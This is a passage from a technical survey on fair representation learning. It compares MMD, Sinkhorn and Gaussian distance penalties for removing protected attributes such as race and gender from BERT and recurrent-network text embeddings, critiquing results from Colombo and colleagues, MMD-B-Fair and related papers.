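Here z denotes embeddings from group 0 and z′ embeddings from group 1. The sums leave out each embedding's comparison with itself, which makes the estimate unbiased (correct on average over many batches).

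The estimate from a single batch can still be far from the correct value. Suppose a batch contains two texts from each group of the example, and σ = 1. Half the time, the two embeddings from group 0 are −1 and +1, and the estimate is 0.135 + 1 − 1.213 = −0.078, although the groups are perfectly separable. The other half of the time, the two embeddings from group 0 are equal, and the estimate is 1 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.787. The average of the two estimates is 0.355, the correct value.

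A simpler version, which also compares each embedding with itself, is never negative but is too high on average. If the distributions are identical and each group has n texts, its expected value is (2/n) · (1 − κ), where κ is the average similarity of two different embeddings. The encoder can reduce this value by moving all embeddings closer together, which has nothing to do with the protected attribute.

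The computation for MMD grows with the square of the batch size, because the formula compares every pair of examples. A batch of 64 has 2,016 pairs, which take negligible time to compare, while a batch of 8,192 has about 34 million. Colombo and colleagues found that an epoch of fine-tuning BERT took about 4% less time with MMD than with an adversary.

Some estimates reduce computation by comparing fewer pairs. Gretton and colleagues describe one that uses each embedding only once, so computation grows in proportion to the batch size, but it needs more data for the same reliability. Another approach splits the sample into blocks and compares only texts in the same block. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) introduces a variant that selects pairs differently, but its computation still grows with the square of the sample size.

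### The wrong bandwidth

Changing the bandwidth σ can change the penalty by several orders of magnitude, even if the embeddings stay the same. The table shows MMD² for the example and its gradient, which is the rate at which MMD² rises as group 0's two values move outwards from −1 and +1. In every row, a perfect attacker always identifies the group correctly.

| Bandwidth σ | MMD² | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
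| 0.1 | 1.50 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.00007 | 0.0003 |

At σ = 0.1 the penalty is large, but the encoder gets almost no gradient because the kernel treats embeddings 1 apart as completely different, and moving them slightly closer hardly changes this. At σ = 10 the kernel treats all the embeddings as nearly identical, so both the penalty and its gradient are tiny. The witness function is 0.00499 at z = 0 and 0.00491 at z = ±1, so an attacker could still separate the groups perfectly by setting a threshold between these values.

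When the kernel width σ is very large, MMD² is approximately the squared distance between the group means divided by σ². The contributions of other differences between the groups shrink faster as σ grows. In the example, where the means are equal, MMD² is about 0.75/σ⁴.

The Gaussian kernel depends only on distance divided by σ, so dividing every embedding by ten has the same effect as multiplying σ by ten. With σ fixed at 1, MMD² falls from 0.355 to 0.00007 if the encoder shrinks its outputs from −1, 0 and +1 to −0.1, 0 and +0.1. The task classifier and an attacker can both undo the change by multiplying their weights by ten. An encoder can therefore lower the penalty almost to zero without removing any information.

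### Choosing the bandwidth from the data

A common remedy is to set σ from the embeddings. Gretton and colleagues use the median distance between points in the combined sample, which they describe as a heuristic compromise between the two extremes. Saillenfest and Lemberger set σ² to the mean squared distance instead. Both rules give σ = 1 in the example if the groups are the same size. If the encoder shrinks the embeddings tenfold, the recalculated σ is also ten times smaller, and MMD² stays at 0.355.

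These rules can still fail when the embeddings vary a lot in ways unrelated to the group. Suppose the encoder adds a second number to each embedding, chosen at random to be −10 or +10 in both groups. The mean rule then sets σ to about 14, and MMD² drops to about 0.00001, although the group can still be determined from the original number.

Using several bandwidths reduces this risk. Saillenfest and Lemberger sum five Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths from one eighth of σ to twice σ. In the example with the extra number, the narrowest kernel alone would give an MMD² of about 0.03. But in their experiments on text embeddings, a single kernel worked about as well, and using more than two brought only marginal gains.

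The shape of the kernel matters too. Colombo and colleagues tried a Laplacian kernel, which led to optimisation problems and poor trade-offs. They also tried a closed-form formula for MMD that assumes both groups are Gaussian, but it gave no protection against the attacker.

### High dimension

The standard BERT model produces embeddings of 768 numbers. If those numbers were independent with variance 1, nearly all pairs of embeddings would be about 39 apart. With σ = 1, the kernel between two typical embeddings would be exp(−768), too small for a computer's usual number format to represent. The median rule avoids this by setting σ to about 39, but nearly all kernel values then lie within a few percent of 0.61.

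Suppose one of the 768 numbers is the z of the example and the rest are noise. MMD² is then about 0.0000002, and with a batch of 8,192 texts, the random variation in the estimate is about 40 times as large. If the groups differed by 1 in the mean of that number, MMD² would be about 0.0004, roughly 2,000 times its value in the first case. In many dimensions, a Gaussian kernel with the median rule therefore mostly compares means. Narrower kernels help little, because with a bandwidth of one eighth of the median distance, a typical kernel value is only about 10⁻¹⁴.

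Gretton and colleagues found that, with 250 samples per group, tests based on MMD performed well compared with other tests on Gaussian distributions with up to 2,500 dimensions. But in the experiment where the groups differed in variance, they did so along every dimension, so each dimension added evidence. A protected attribute that affects the shape of the distribution in only a few directions is much harder to detect.

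Real embeddings are less extreme than this example because their coordinates are correlated. Saillenfest and Lemberger used batches of at least 8,192 to remove gender and 2,048 to remove race, and found that batches of 512 were often competitive. They also found that strong linear signals can remain after MMD training, even though wide kernels are most sensitive to differences in means.

### Why a small MMD does not limit an attacker

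MMD is appealing largely because, with characteristic kernels such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if P0 = P1. Gretton and colleagues prove this for a related class, universal kernels, on a closed and bounded set of embeddings. If MMD is zero, every weighted sum of the kernel's features has the same average in both groups. These sums can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so every continuous function must also have the same average in both groups, which is possible only if the distributions are identical.

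The theorem applies when MMD is exactly zero for the whole population. Training achieves only a small value on finite batches, which guarantees much less.

If the kernel never exceeds 1, as with the Gaussian, then no function with ‖f‖ ≤ 1 goes above 1 or below −1. The difference between the groups' averages of such a function is at most twice the total variation distance (TV), so

MMD ≤ 2 · TV

On groups of equal size, the best attacker's accuracy is ½ + TV/2, which is at least ½ + MMD/4. In the example with σ = 1, MMD is 0.595, so the best attacker must reach at least 65%. With σ = 10, the bound drops to 50.2%. The best attacker's actual accuracy is 100% in both cases. MMD, like an attacker's score, gives only a lower limit on leakage.

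The gap arises because MMD considers only functions with a norm of at most 1. To score group 1 one point higher than group 0 on average, a function needs a norm of at least 1/MMD, which is 1.7 at σ = 1 and 116 at σ = 10. MMD therefore excludes such a function, but an attacker can use it.

Gretton and colleagues make an argument, similar to the earlier birthday paradox, that applies to any test with a fixed sample size. Suppose group 0's embeddings follow a continuous distribution, and every text in group 1 gets one of 1,024 fixed embeddings that were drawn at random from that distribution. In a batch with 32 texts from each group, group 1's embeddings contain no repeats more than 60% of the time, and when they contain none, they look exactly like a sample from group 0's distribution. The expected MMD² is at most 0.001 with any bandwidth. Yet TV is 1, and an attacker who learned the 1,024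 embeddings would always identify the group correctly. This case is artificial, like the earlier coin-toss encoder.

Worst-case bounds on sampling error are also too loose to help with small batches. Under Gretton and colleagues' bound, an MMD estimate from 32 texts per group is within 1.39 of the true value with 95% confidence, which excludes almost nothing because MMD with a Gaussian kernel can never exceed 1.41. With 4,096 texts per group, the margin is 0.12. They note that these bounds are conservative, and typical errors are smaller.

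MMD is also insensitive to leaks that affect few people. Suppose 1% of group 1's texts have embeddings that never occur in group 0, and the rest follow group 0's distribution. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, shows that MMD² shrinks with the square of the affected share, while the gap in the witness function shrinks only in proportion to it. MMD² is therefore at most 0.0002. An attacker's overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem either, since it could be at most 50.5%, but the attacker could identify the affected people's group with certainty. An audit can look for such cases by computing the witness function for individual embeddings.

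MMD can still be useful for comparing similar encoders. Colombo and colleagues saved 50 versions of their encoders during training and found a correlation of at least 0.78 between MMD and a new attacker's accuracy. This supports using MMD to track training progress, but a correlation does not show how accurate an attacker could be at a given MMD value.

### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

*The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) introduced the MMD penalty to fair representation learning. Researchers had already used the penalty to make features from different kinds of data indistinguishable, the same problem that led to gradient reversal.

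Their encoder turns a record and its protected attribute S into a noisy embedding, and the decoder also receives S, as in the reconstruction methods of the previous section. But the model also learns to predict Y, which can bring information about S back into the embedding if Y and S are correlated. Louizos and colleagues added the MMD penalty to remove that information. For attributes with more than two values, they compared each group with the whole population.

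To avoid the quadratic cost, they approximated the Gaussian kernel with D = 500 random features of the form

√(2/D) · cos(u·z/σ + b)

The vector u contains draws from a standard normal distribution, and b is a random angle. The program averages these features in each group and takes the squared distance between the averages, so computation time grows only linearly with batch size. However, if the 500 features stay fixed, the theorem about characteristic kernels no longer applies, and MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ.

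Most of the fairness tests used tables of census, credit and hospital records. On the census records, the penalty considerably reduced the demographic parity gap. The hospital records are a poor test of usefulness, because only 15% of patients were admitted and every classifier seemed to predict "not admitted" for everyone.

Louizos and colleagues also tested the method on Amazon reviews, represented by counts of words and word pairs. The task was to predict sentiment while hiding the type of product, such as books or kitchen goods. Across twelve combinations of training and target products, a random forest identified the product type with 53% to 56% accuracy and logistic regression with 56% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Logistic regression was more accurate in all twelve cases. Sentiment accuracy was higher than the published figures for an adversarial network in nine of the twelve.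 They did not report results for the same model without the MMD penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed on this dataset.

Using a noisy sample of each embedding, rather than its mean, made the attribute harder to recover. Similar models are still used. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), for example, trains an autoencoder with an MMD penalty to summarise each record in a single number that should be independent of the protected attribute.

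### MMD-B-Fair: minimising the power of a test

The raw value of MMD² has no natural scale, since 0.001 may be a clear difference with one kernel and mere noise with another. Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, therefore minimise the power of a statistical test, the probability that it detects a difference between the groups. The test multiplies the estimated MMD² by m, the number of samples per group, and reports a difference if the result exceeds a threshold c. The threshold is set so that false alarms occur at a chosen rate α, typically 5%. For large samples, the power is approximately

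Φ((MMD² − c/m) / √V)

where V is the variance of the estimate and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Earlier work maximised this power to build better tests, which is easier because the threshold c hardly matters when a difference is large. Researchers could therefore ignore c and maximise MMD²/√V. Without c, however, the formula never gives a power below 50%, so it cannot be used to train an encoder that should reduce the power to 5%.

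Estimating the threshold c takes a lot of computation because c changes with the embeddings. The standard method repeatedly shuffles the group labels and recalculates MMD, which takes perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications as calculating MMD alone. Deka and Sutherland found that the threshold and MMD were strongly dependent when both came from the same batch, and that training then rarely reduced the test's power below about 50%. Using separate data for the threshold helped but halved the effective batch size.

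Their solution is to minimise the power of a different test. A block test splits the data into b blocks of B samples each and averages the MMD² estimates from all blocks. By the central limit theorem, this average is approximately normal when b is large, whether or not the groups differ. The threshold therefore needs no shuffling, and the power is approximately

Φ(√b · MMD²/√V_B − t)

where V_B is the variance for one block and t is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. If MMD² is zero, the formula gives exactly 5%. If √b · MMD²/√V_B is 3.29, it gives 95%. The program never splits the batch. It estimates MMD² and V_B from all the samples and puts them into the formula.

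Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the incentive to shrink the embeddings, because shrinking reduces MMD² and its standard deviation by about the same factor when the groups differ in their means. The encoder could still leave group differences at scales that a single bandwidth misses, so Deka and Sutherland calculate the test power for a grid of bandwidths and penalise the highest value. The full loss also includes the ordinary task loss and a term that rewards high power for telling the task labels apart.

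The method can compare the groups overall or within each task label. The overall comparison doesn't need examples labeled for both the task and the protected attribute, so the task data and the protected-attribute data can come from separate collections.

All the experiments used tables rather than text. The tasks were to predict income from census records while hiding gender, reoffending from criminal records while hiding race, and a mortality index from insurance records while hiding age. On the census data, new two-layer attackers stayed at 50% for both versions. On the other two datasets, no method kept attackers at 50%. Attackers easily recovered the attribute from the embeddings of two adversarial methods, even when the penalty was strong.

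Deka and Sutherland then used the insurance embeddings for five new tasks, predicting different medical conditions without a further fairness penalty. The table shows averages over the five tasks. It leaves out the two adversarial methods because their published parity scores are identical for all five tasks, which suggests an error. The contrastive method is from Gupta and colleagues, and sIPM measures the distance between groups with a simple trained function.

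| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | 60.1% | 1.5 points |
| sIPM | 71.5% | 28.7 points |
| MMD-B-Fair, groups compared overall | 69.9% | 21.0 points |
| MMD-B-Fair, groups compared within labels | 69.5% | 11.0 points |

The version that compares groups within labels gave the best compromise here. Its gap was less than half that of sIPM, and its accuracy was only two points lower. It also had a smaller parity gap than the version that compares groups overall, even though the overall version targets that gap directly. Deka and Sutherland note that the overall version performs poorly when the task label and the protected attribute are strongly correlated.

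They also tried using MMD² divided by its standard deviation as the penalty, instead of the power. This penalty overwhelmed the task loss, and the embeddings were perfectly fair but useless for the task. Their main comparison omits an ordinary MMD penalty, so it is unclear how much of the method's performance comes from using the power.

The census embeddings also show how a fixed set of kernels can miss information. Attackers had stayed at 50%, but Deka and Sutherland then trained a new MMD test that used a small neural network to learn its own features. With the version of the penalty that compares groups overall, this test used only 64 samples at a time and still detected gender differences more often than false alarms would explain, at every penalty weight. The differences were much harder to detect with the version that compares groups within labels. The detected differences show that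 the embeddings were not independent of gender, but not that anyone could reliably identify an individual's gender from them.

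## Adversarial, information and distance penalties compared on the same text encoders

The results so far come from different encoders, data and attackers, so they don't show which kind of penalty works best. The most direct comparison is in the 2022 paper by Colombo and colleagues. They reimplemented an adversary and the Rényi surrogate for mutual information, added five penalties based on distances between the groups, and trained with each of the seven on the same tweets.

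### Design of the experiment

Colombo and colleagues trained a small recurrent encoder from random weights for 30,000 steps and fine-tuned a BERT encoder for 10,000 steps. They trained the encoders to predict sentiment or mentions while hiding race on DIAL, and to predict mentions while hiding age or gender on PAN16.

The penalty weight λ took five values: 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Seven penalties, five weights, four combinations of task and attribute, and two encoders give 280 settings. Colombo and colleagues report training "over 280" networks, so they probably trained only one per setting.

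They then trained new attackers with three hidden layers on the embeddings. From each training run, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest leakage on validation data. This rule ignores task accuracy, so some networks may score lower on the task than they would have with a different checkpoint.

### Distances other than MMD

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that group 0's embeddings would have to move to match group 1's distribution. If πij is the share of probability that moves from embedding zi in group 0 to embedding z′j in group 1, then

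W = min over π: Σ πij · ‖zi − z′j‖

In the earlier example, where z is −1 or +1 in group 0 and always 0 in group 1, every embedding in group 0 has to move by 1, so W is 1. Unlike a Gaussian kernel, this distance has no bandwidth, and its gradient doesn't fade when the groups are far apart. But as with MMD at a fixed bandwidth, the encoder can lower the distance by shrinking the embeddings.

Computing W exactly for n texts takes time proportional to n³ log n. The Sinkhorn method reduces this to n² by adding a term ε · Σ πij log πij, which favours spreading each embedding's probability over many destinations. The result, Wε, is no longer zero for identical groups. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting each group's distance to itself:

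SD = Wε(P0, P1) − ½ · Wε(P0, P0) − ½ · Wε(P1, P1)

In the example, SD is close to 1 when ε is very small and close to 0.5 when ε is very large. In the limit of large ε, it equals half the squared MMD for the kernel −‖a − b‖, so the Sinkhorn divergence lies between the Wasserstein distance and a form of MMD.

The other three distances assume that each group's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated coordinates. The program then needs only the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate in each group:

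- The Gaussian Wasserstein penalty is ‖m0 − m1‖² + Σj (d0j − d1j)², where m0 and m1 are the group means and d0j and d1j are the standard deviations of coordinate j.
- The Jeffrey divergence is the average of KL(P0‖P1) and KL(P1‖P0). The Gaussian formula in the paper's appendix covers only one direction, so it is unclear which version the experiments used.
- The Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path from one Gaussian to the other. A change counts as large if it makes the distribution easy to tell from the previous one, so moving the mean by 1 is a long step for a narrow Gaussian and a short one for a wide Gaussian.

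### Results on BERT

The table gives Colombo and colleagues' results on DIAL, where random guessing scores about 50% for both the task label and race. Each row shows results for one selected λ per task.

| Penalty on BERT | λ | Sentiment accuracy | Leakage | λ | Mention accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.2% | 76.7% | 0 | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Adversary | 0.1 | 74.9% | 72.3% | 0.1 | 82.2% | 75.3% |
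| Mutual information | 0.1 | 74.5% | 70.3% | 10 | 74.9% | 55.0% |
| MMD | 0.1 | 71.0% | 56.2% | 0.1 | 80.0% | 52.4% |
| Sinkhorn | 0.1 | 73.8% | 54.3% | 0.1 | 78.4% | 52.3% |
| Gaussian Wasserstein | 0.01 | 72.3% | 54.2% | 0.01 | 79.0% | 53.0% |
| Jeffrey | 10 | 56.7% | 56.7% | 1 | 53.5% | 56.9% |
| Fisher-Rao | 10 | 57.4% | 57.4% | 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |

MMD and Sinkhorn removed far more information about race than the adversary did. On the sentiment task, the adversary eliminated about a sixth of the attacker's advantage over guessing, MMD about three quarters, and Sinkhorn more than four fifths. Sinkhorn's task accuracy was only 1.1 points below the adversary's. On the mention task, MMD had 5 points more task accuracy than the mutual-information penalty and slightly less leakage.

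With BERT at λ = 0.1, Sinkhorn lowered task accuracy by 2.4 points on sentiment and 3.3 on mentions, while MMD lowered it by 5.2 on sentiment and 1.7 on mentions. Colombo and colleagues write that both protect BERT well at this setting with less than 3% loss in task accuracy, but only two of the four results support this. The undefended sentiment classifier is only 26.2 points more accurate than guessing, so MMD removed about a fifth of that margin.

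They recommend Sinkhorn for pre-trained encoders, but MMD did better in their own results on PAN16. With gender as the protected attribute, BERT had 85.7% task accuracy and 51.4% leakage with MMD, compared with 80.7% and 51.7% with Sinkhorn. With age, MMD's task accuracy was again 5 points higher, but its leakage was also 2 points higher.

### Results on the recurrent network

The advantage of MMD and Sinkhorn mostly disappears on the recurrent network.

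| Penalty on the recurrent network | Sentiment accuracy | Leakage | Mention accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 68.7% | 77.5% | 66.1% |
| Adversary | 71.9% | 56.1% | 77.0% | 55.4% |
| Mutual information | 71.6% | 56.3% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| MMD | 70.3% | 55.7% | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| Sinkhorn | 70.4% | 56.5% | 77.8% | 56.8% |
| Gaussian Wasserstein | 69.3% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 50.0% |
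| Jeffrey | 70.0% | 54.1% | 73.4% | 53.3% |
| Fisher-Rao | 57.6% | 52.0% | 75.6% | 53.6% |

On mentions, MMD left more leakage than the adversary, 58.0% compared with 55.4%. On sentiment, it left 0.4 points less leakage but lost 1.6 points more task accuracy, and differences this small mean little with a single run. The Gaussian Wasserstein penalty was the only one to reduce the attacker to chance on both tasks, and on mentions it did so without reducing task accuracy.

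The recurrent network's results for gender on PAN16 add no usable evidence. For all seven penalties, they are nearly identical to the results for race on DIAL mentions, although the data and protected attribute differ. The leakage values for MMD and Sinkhorn are swapped, with MMD at 56.8% on PAN16 and 58.0% on DIAL, and Sinkhorn the reverse. This looks like a copying error and leaves some doubt about which value belongs to MMD on DIAL, but both are higher than the adversary's 55.4%.

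### The choice of penalty weight

Testing a single λ per method does not show how much control each penalty gives. Colombo and colleagues found that the distance penalties gave little control on BERT. Small weights protected race only lightly without reducing task accuracy, while larger weights protected it strongly but destroyed features the task needed, with a steep transition between the two.

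Part of this may come from the choice of weights. Each λ is ten times the previous one, so the effects of values such as 0.03 and 0.3 are unknown. Adversarial training may also have worked better with a λ between 0.1 and 1.

A λ that works well for one encoder can also work poorly for another. Between the recurrent network and BERT, the selected value fell from 10 to 0.1 for MMD and from 10 to 0.01 for the Gaussian Wasserstein penalty. The Wasserstein penalty sums differences over all coordinates and grows with their scale, so the same λ can have a much stronger effect on a larger embedding. Colombo and colleagues don't report the bandwidth σ for MMD or ε for Sinkhorn, both of which affect the size of the penalty.

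### Why matching means and variances is not enough

In Colombo and colleagues' results, the Wasserstein version of the Gaussian penalty at λ = 0.01 did better than MMD on sentiment, in both accuracy and leakage, and almost as well on mentions. This contradicts their conclusion that all three Gaussian penalties can hide race in BERT embeddings only by greatly reducing task performance. The Wasserstein penalty failed at higher weights, and at λ = 0.1 BERT no longer learned the mention task properly.

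The Jeffrey and Fisher-Rao penalties did fail. Three of their four results on DIAL have the same number for task accuracy and leakage, which suggests another copying error. But the penalties also failed on PAN16, where the two numbers differ. Task accuracy there fell from 87.0% to between 62% and 67%, and attackers still scored between 54% and 59%.

All three penalties fail to detect differences between groups that have the same means and variances. Suppose z is −1 or +1 with equal probability in group 0. In group 1, z is 0 half the time and otherwise −√2 or +√2 with equal probability. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so all three penalties are zero, yet an attacker can always identify the group from z.

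The Gaussian penalties also miss differences in correlation between groups, because they assume uncorrelated coordinates. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, each −1 or +1 with equal probability. The coordinates are always equal in group 0 and always opposite in group 1. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so the Gaussian penalties are again zero, but MMD² with σ = 1 is 0.75 and the ordinary Wasserstein distance is 2.

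Colombo and colleagues checked the assumption on PAN16 and found that the coordinates became less correlated as λ increased. The lower correlation makes leaks of the second kind less likely, but it doesn't show that the embeddings are Gaussian, so it doesn't rule out leaks of the first kind.

These gaps explain why leakage can remain, but not why BERT stopped learning the task, which may be partly due to sampling noise. Even if two groups had identical Gaussian distributions over 768 coordinates, a batch with 32 texts from each group would give an average Jeffrey divergence of about 50. The encoder cannot reduce this divergence by shrinking the embeddings, because it measures differences relative to each coordinate's spread. At λ = 10, the penalty would add about 500 to the loss, while guessing on a balanced two-class task adds only 0.69.

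### Training time

The distance penalties reduced training time only modestly, although Colombo and colleagues present them as much easier to use on large datasets. Fine-tuning BERT with MMD took about 14% less time per epoch than with the mutual-information penalty and about 4% less than with the adversary. On the recurrent network, MMD took 22% and 6% less time, respectively. Sinkhorn was slightly slower than MMD, and on the recurrent network it was only 1% faster than the adversary.

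The savings are small because BERT does nearly all the computation. It has about 110 million parameters, and the networks for the mutual-information penalty add about 15,000. A BERT model took roughly three hours to train, so a 4% saving is about seven minutes. Not having to tune an inner loop probably saves more, although someone must still choose σ for MMD and ε for Sinkhorn.

### The value of the penalty as a guide to leakage

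If the penalty reliably indicated leakage, developers could compare encoders without training a new attacker each time. MMD's correlation of at least 0.78 with attackers' accuracy suggests this might work. The other distances correlated as strongly, except on the mention task, where the correlation was weaker for the Jeffrey divergence on both encoders and for Fisher-Rao on BERT.

The adversarial and mutual-information losses correlated poorly with leakage, as expected, since both also depend on how well an auxiliary network is trained.

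The distances' high correlations are less informative than they seem, because the checkpoints cover very different values of λ. Suppose half the checkpoints have a penalty of about 1 and leakage of about 75%, and the other half have a penalty of about 0 and leakage of about 55%. If the penalty varies randomly by 0.1 within each half and leakage by 3 points, the overall correlation is 0.94, even though the penalty does not predict leakage within either half. The steep transition on BERT makes this pattern likely. Developers can therefore use the penalty to tell when training has moved from high to low leakage, but they still need attackers to choose between similar encoders.

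### A partial repetition in 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on newer encoders. The closest attempt is the 2023 CLINIC paper, by the same four authors as the 2022 paper (Colombo and colleagues). They trained the adversary and the Rényi surrogate again on DIAL but left out MMD and Sinkhorn.

On BERT, the new results for both methods were within a point of the old ones, but on the recurrent network they were very different. In the 2022 results, the adversary lowered leakage on the sentiment task from 68.7% to 56.1% and reduced task accuracy by 1.3 points. In the 2023 results, it lowered leakage only from 73.2% to 70.2%, and task accuracy fell from 62.7% to 58.4%.

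The learning rate for this encoder was ten times higher in 2023. Colombo and colleagues also selected the checkpoint with the lowest penalty instead of the lowest leakage. This puts the adversary and the Rényi surrogate at a disadvantage, because the 2022 paper found that their penalty values are poor indicators of leakage.

They also tested three smaller pre-trained encoders, DistilBERT, ALBERT and SqueezeBERT. For λ above 0.1, adversarial training failed on all three, with task accuracy near 50%. The steep transition seen on BERT appeared again with every method they tried, including CLINIC, so it is not specific to the distance penalties.

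A stronger adversarial method also narrowed the gap with MMD on sentiment. Colombo and colleagues ran the adversarial scrubber of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues on BERT, and it reached 74.5% accuracy with 60.0% leakage, compared with 72.3% leakage for the ordinary adversary from 2022. Some of MMD's lead on sentiment was therefore due to a weak adversarial baseline. On mentions, the scrubber did much worse than MMD had, with 73.5% accuracy and 64.0% leakage.

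### Later Wasserstein methods

Comparing embeddings with hundreds of coordinates takes many samples. If two groups of 32 embeddings come from the same standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions, even the best matching leaves pairs about 38 apart, so the estimated Wasserstein distance is also about 38 when the true value is zero. As with MMD, the problem is milder for real embeddings, and a larger ε also reduces it.

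Jourdan, Tshiongo Kaninku and colleagues (2023), in *How optimal transport can tackle gender biases in multi-class neural-network classifiers*, avoided this problem by penalising predictions instead of embeddings. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict professions from Bias in Bios and chose two professions to correct, surgeon and model. For each, they compared the probabilities the classifier gave to the right profession for men and women. Each probability is a single number, so computing the Wasserstein distance only requires comparing the quantiles of the two groups.

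The penalty reduced the true-positive-rate gap for both professions, nearly halving it for the profession "model", but slightly lowered overall accuracy. Training time rose from about 36 to 70 hours, partly because each step needed extra predictions to estimate the quantiles. Because the penalty applies only to two outputs, the embedding can still reveal gender, though the penalty was not designed to remove that leakage.

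Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Text Classification with Wasserstein Independence*, returned to hidden features but kept BERT frozen. Their method works as follows:

1. A small network learns to predict S from the frozen embeddings. On biographies, labels for 1% of the training data were enough for 99% accuracy.
2. A second network learns the target task from the same embeddings.
3. The penalty is the Wasserstein distance between real pairs of features, one from each network for the same text, and pairs in which the features come from different texts. It is zero if the two sets of features are independent.
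4. A third network, the critic, estimates this distance and needs its own updates during training.

The method therefore again needs the inner loop that the 2022 distances had removed. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, extended the tests to embeddings from a much newer model built on Mistral-7B. The table combines their main results.

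| Data and embeddings | Penalty | Task accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL tweets | None | 72.3% | 38.8 | 87.9% |
| DIAL tweets | Wasserstein | 75.2% | 8.6 | 86.9% |
| Biographies, BERT | None | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Biographies, BERT | Wasserstein | 82.4% | 11.0 | 96.5% |
| Biographies, Mistral-based | None | 85.5% | 13.9 | 97.9% |
| Biographies, Mistral-based | Adversary | 84.8% | 9.7 | 89.1% |
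| Biographies, Mistral-based | Wasserstein | 85.2% | 10.0 | 97.8% |

The decisions became more equal, but race or gender could still be recovered from the features almost as easily as before. The frozen encoder cannot fully explain this, because in the same comparison on tweets, a contrastive penalty reduced leakage to 54.2% with 75.8% task accuracy, also without fine-tuning BERT.

The critic is a more likely cause. On biographies, the first network's features identify gender almost perfectly, so an attacker using task features independent of them could do little better than guess. Leteno and colleagues restrict every weight in the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01, which may make the critic too weak to detect much of the remaining dependence.

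On biographies encoded with BERT, raising λ from 1 to 100 reduced leakage from 96.7% to 77.7% and lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. This trade-off was much more gradual than in the 2022 experiments. On tweets, leakage never fell below 81%, while accuracy dropped to 67.9%.

Leteno and colleagues also report that the adversary's leakage on the Mistral-based embeddings had a standard deviation of 8 points across training runs. If the adversary varied as much in 2022, a single run could have landed well above or below its typical result. Its deficit of 16 to 23 points against MMD on BERT is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but the differences of 1 to 3 points on the recurrent network could be.

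A Sinkhorn penalty can also reduce the distance it targets without improving decisions. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, re-examined a method that fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to detect the eye disease glaucoma. The penalty penalizes differences between each group and all patients in how well eye scans match their clinical notes. It reduced the Sinkhorn distances but improved neither fairness nor accuracy, and replacing Sinkhorn with MMD made no difference. One possible reason is that the penalty does not directly constrain the scores used for diagnosis, which measure how well a scan matches the phrases "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma".

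## Kernel penalties applied to frozen language-model embeddings

Most of the methods so far train the encoder itself, which requires access to its weights. Many users lack that access because a company may supply embeddings without releasing the model. Retraining a large model for each protected attribute also takes a lot of compute. Post-hoc erasure leaves the model frozen and trains a much smaller function that maps each frozen embedding F to an erased embedding Z.

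A later program that receives only Z cannot extract more information about S than Z contains, so one erased embedding can serve many tasks. The protection fails if that program can also obtain F or the text. Developers often have to train the erasure function without task labels, because they do not yet know how others will use the embeddings. The function then has to preserve as much information other than S as possible.

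Papers on kernel erasure compare their methods mainly with four others:

- LEACE, the linear method described earlier, equalises the groups' mean embeddings with the smallest possible average squared change.
- FaRM trains a network to spread each group's embeddings evenly in all directions.
- KRaM is a kernel version of FaRM.
- Adversarial scrubbing, also described earlier, retrains BERT against an adversary, so it is not post-hoc.

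Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, introduced FaRM. They measure the spread of n embeddings, each consisting of d numbers, by the bits needed to store one embedding to a precision ε:

rate = ½ · log₂ det(I + d/(nε²) · Σi zi·ziᵀ)

With all embeddings scaled to the same length, the rate is highest when they vary equally in every direction. FaRM maximises the rate of all embeddings together plus the average rate within the groups, so that members of a group have as little as possible in common. But the rate stays the same if every embedding in a group changes sign. Group 1's embeddings could therefore be the negatives of group 0's while both rates are at their maximum, and an attacker could still separate the groups.

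On frozen BERT embeddings of Bias in Bios, FaRM reduced a newly trained classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.6% to 55.6%, close to guessing. Accuracy at predicting profession also fell, from 80.9% to 55.8%.

### LEOPARD: a projection trained with MMD

Saillenfest and Lemberger call their 2025 method LEOPARD. It uses an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions of the embedding space and deletes the rest. If U is a table with d rows and r columns, and the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, then the erased embedding is Z = UUᵀF. The rank r is the number of directions kept. Training works as follows:

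1. U starts by keeping the first r coordinates.
2. The program projects a large batch of embeddings and computes MMD² between the two groups.
3. A gradient step on U lowers MMD² + γ · ‖UᵀU − I‖². The second term keeps the columns perpendicular and of length 1, so U cannot simply collapse all embeddings to a point.
4. After training, the program replaces UUᵀ with the nearest exact projection.

The loss has no task term, so the rank of the projection sets the trade-off instead of a penalty weight λ. At full rank the projection deletes nothing. With each reduction in rank, it can remove more information about S, along with more of all other information.

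Saillenfest and Lemberger value the projection because it preserves distances between embeddings, but it preserves differences only in the directions it keeps. Two embeddings that differ only in a deleted direction become identical.

### Why LEACE has to come first

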